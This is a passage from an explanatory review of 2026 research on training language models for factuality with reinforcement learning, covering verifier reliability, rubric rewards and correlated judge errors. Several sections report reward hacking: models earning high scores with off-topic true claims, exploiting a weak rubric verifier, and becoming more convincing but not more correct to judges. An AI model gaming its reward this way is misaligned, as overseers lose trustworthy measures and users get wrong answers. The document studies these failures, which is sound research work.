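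### One base model and one test

For the main comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. The test had 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, 817 from TruthfulQA (which asks about common misconceptions), 495 requests for biographies and 253 more varied requests from a set called Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore split the long answers into claims and checked each against ten web search results. In the table, *supported* is the average share of an answer's claims that passed, and *relevant* is the share that passed and also addressed the request, according to a language model:

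| Method | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Biographies: supported | Biographies: relevant | Alpaca-Fact: supported | Alpaca-Fact: relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
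| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. The only two significant gains were on biographies, after removing irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision rose to 37.2%, but its biographies were about three words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. FactGRPO's F1 score, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, rose from 32.5 to 34.2, but this gain is not significant if the target number of claims in the F1 formula is 23 instead of 20.

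On SimpleQA, the model's accuracy rose slightly after FactGRPO, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers, which the accuracy score alone does not show. Before training, it answered 34 questions correctly and 154 wrongly, and declined the rest. After training, it answered 52 correctly and 534 wrongly.

### Supported claims that don't answer the question

VeriScore accepts any true statement, even if it is irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. They added the LLM judge to the reward to discourage such answers.

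In the configuration they released, the judge carries little weight. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, the reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + 0.1\,w$$

where $w$ is 1 if the judge prefers the answer and 0 otherwise. (The released settings give the separate bonus for the number of claims a weight of zero.) A relevant biography with 10 supported claims out of 20 earns at most 0.58, while an off-topic answer with 13 supported claims out of 13 earns 0.93. Amatya and colleagues found real cases of this. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, their model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do, which earned 0.93 for factuality.

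Such irrelevant but supported claims occurred in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with their number. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward formula allows it, but their data don't show that training made such claims more common. The other methods with long answers had them in up to 46% of biographies. The untrained model averaged 1.4 irrelevant supported claims per biography and FactGRPO 1.1, calculated by subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported ones. On Alpaca-Fact, the figures are 4.0 and 4.4.

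Filtering out irrelevant claims lowers precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, excluding FAITH. The true effect is probably smaller, because the filter seems to remove some relevant claims too. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

The study also blames rewards that favour length, format or brevity. FAITH's training, for example, accepts an answer that is only part of the reference answer. But most of the changes happened before reinforcement learning, when the models learned from example answers. That earlier stage shortened FAITH's biographies from 274 words to 3, and reinforcement learning left them at 3. The earlier stage also lowered FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA to 23.6%, close to the final 23.1%. The experiment therefore gives more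 evidence about the effect of the example answers than about what the rewards would do in a longer run.

### How much the evaluation matters

Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods with long answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The drop differed enough between methods to change the ranking. FactGRPO and FLAME moved from just below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

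The choice of judge also affects scores. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. Amatya and colleagues conclude that such choices change scores more than any method does. This is true of FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL, which stayed within two points of the untrained model on TruthfulQA, but not of FactGRPO and FAITH, whose losses of 18 and 25 points remained large with either judge.

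VeriScore did reasonably well in the hand check, matching 84% of the labels on which both researchers agreed. Its mistakes were mostly rejections. The researchers confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so the precision scores it gives are probably somewhat too low.

### Limits of the reproduction

The test disadvantaged some methods more than others. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and all five methods trained small adapters (sets of added weights) instead of the whole model. FactGRPO gained almost nothing in this shorter run, but that doesn't refute the result Chen and colleagues reported with the full training, an increase in biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1%.

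FLAME's designers released no code, so Amatya and colleagues substituted other reward models. They tested FAITH without its final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved documents and probably accounts for most of the published gain of about ten points. They also trained each method only once. They wrote to all five groups of authors, but only FAITH's had replied by publication. Those authors supplied the missing data for the final stage and confirmed that they had lost that stage's configuration for Llama 3.

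Chen and colleagues tried to guard against overfitting to one judge by training with a faster version of VeriScore and evaluating with the original. They describe this check as partial evidence against such overfitting. But both versions follow the same procedure, and neither checks relevance. A more independent evaluator would be more likely to find the verifier's mistakes.

### A weak and a strong verifier

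In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested such an evaluator in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their rewards use *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for each question. An LLM verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Rubric grading is similar to entailment checking. One medical criterion requires that the answer "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". To check it, the verifier in effect treats the answer as the premise and the criterion as the hypothesis, whereas the systems described earlier took the hypotheses from the answer. This reversal encourages longer answers, since every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion, while a reward for the share of supported claims favours short ones. Some criteria, such as clear language, are unrelated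 to entailment.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

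Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
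|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise with GPT-4o-mini may come from the way it is measured. Once a model stops improving, fewer of the newly accepted criteria are real gains, so random changes in the verifier's verdicts make up a larger share of them. However, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to the end of training while the panel's scores levelled off, which suggests exploitation.

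HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians and graded here by GPT-4.1, showed the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The GPT-4o-mini run lost about a fifth of its gain after the peak, though the model still scored higher than before training. A developer watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

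Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted criteria that the answer met only in part (36% of mistakes), gave credit for things the answer only implied (35%), or accepted a related statement in place of the required one (29%). Entailment models have similar trouble with compound claims.

Some of the errors attributed to GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B had macro F1 scores of 80.2 and 80.1, the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. By this measure, the panel was no better than GPT-OSS-120B, the verifier it was checking.

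### When a correct verdict rewards a worse answer

Even a perfect verifier can only apply the rubric it has. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

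The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewards including something, and less than 9% rewards avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the preference for the original model, because they required judges to mark down a long answer with several errors against a shorter, accurate one. On HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Still, the result shows that a panel with the same instructions as the training verifier can miss a problem, however accurate its judgements are.

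### Blind spots that judges share

The evaluation of Authored-Sentence Credit used an outside judge to find mistakes peculiar to the training verifier. An outside judge is most useful for this purpose, and much less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the verifier.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts to choose between its answers. The judges never saw the correct answers, which Zhou used only to measure accuracy. After training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were right, about the same as before. Other models also accepted more of the wrong answers:

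| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma together | 44% | 55% |

A developer who checked the model with Llama would have seen a smaller improvement than the training judge showed, and could easily have taken it as confirmation that the model had improved. EvidenceRL's second NLI model also showed smaller gains, so that check can't rule out that both judges make the same mistakes either. Using several judges as the reward didn't solve the problem. When Zhou required all three to accept an answer during training, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, accepted 85%.

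Zhou's experiment is an extreme case because it kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. With normal reasoning, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy was only about nine points. Unlike an entailment verifier, the judges also had no evidence to compare the answers with, although a figure from the wrong year can look plausible even when checked against its source.

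As a judge, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, compared with 72% when its instructions only told it to recompute the result. FinGround checks ratios in a similar way, by recalculating them. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and it made a small judge worse in a test on programming tasks.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap on NLI itself. Nine language models from seven developers labelled 1,000 premise-hypothesis pairs that 100 people had also labelled. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about as much as

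$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. By the same formula, a panel of three would be worth 1.7. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the error rates would be lower on clearer claims, but a unanimous panel is evidently much weaker evidence than nine separate opinions.

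### Answers that a model stops giving

Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers, which is harder to notice because the missing answers never reach the evaluation. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short questions or say "I don't know". The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had named correctly before, although none of these questions had been in the training data. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model still gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

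Judges from four developers tended to reject the same answers, and training with a majority vote of five judges led two models to refuse 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals that they could previously answer. The total number of refusals was about the same as when answers were rejected at random at the same rate, so neither accuracy nor the refusal rate revealed the problem. By contrast, when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question and did not carry the error over to other questions.

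These models answered from memory, and Yue and Vance did not test longer answers. But entailment verifiers also reject some kinds of correct claim more than others. For example, MiniCheck rejected a correct figure from a balance sheet that had lost its layout. If it did this regularly during training, a model might learn to leave such figures out, and an outside judge that scored only the remaining claims would not detect the omission. To catch this, Yue and Vance recommend counting, by question type, the verifier's rejections of known correct answers before training and the model's refusals afterwards.
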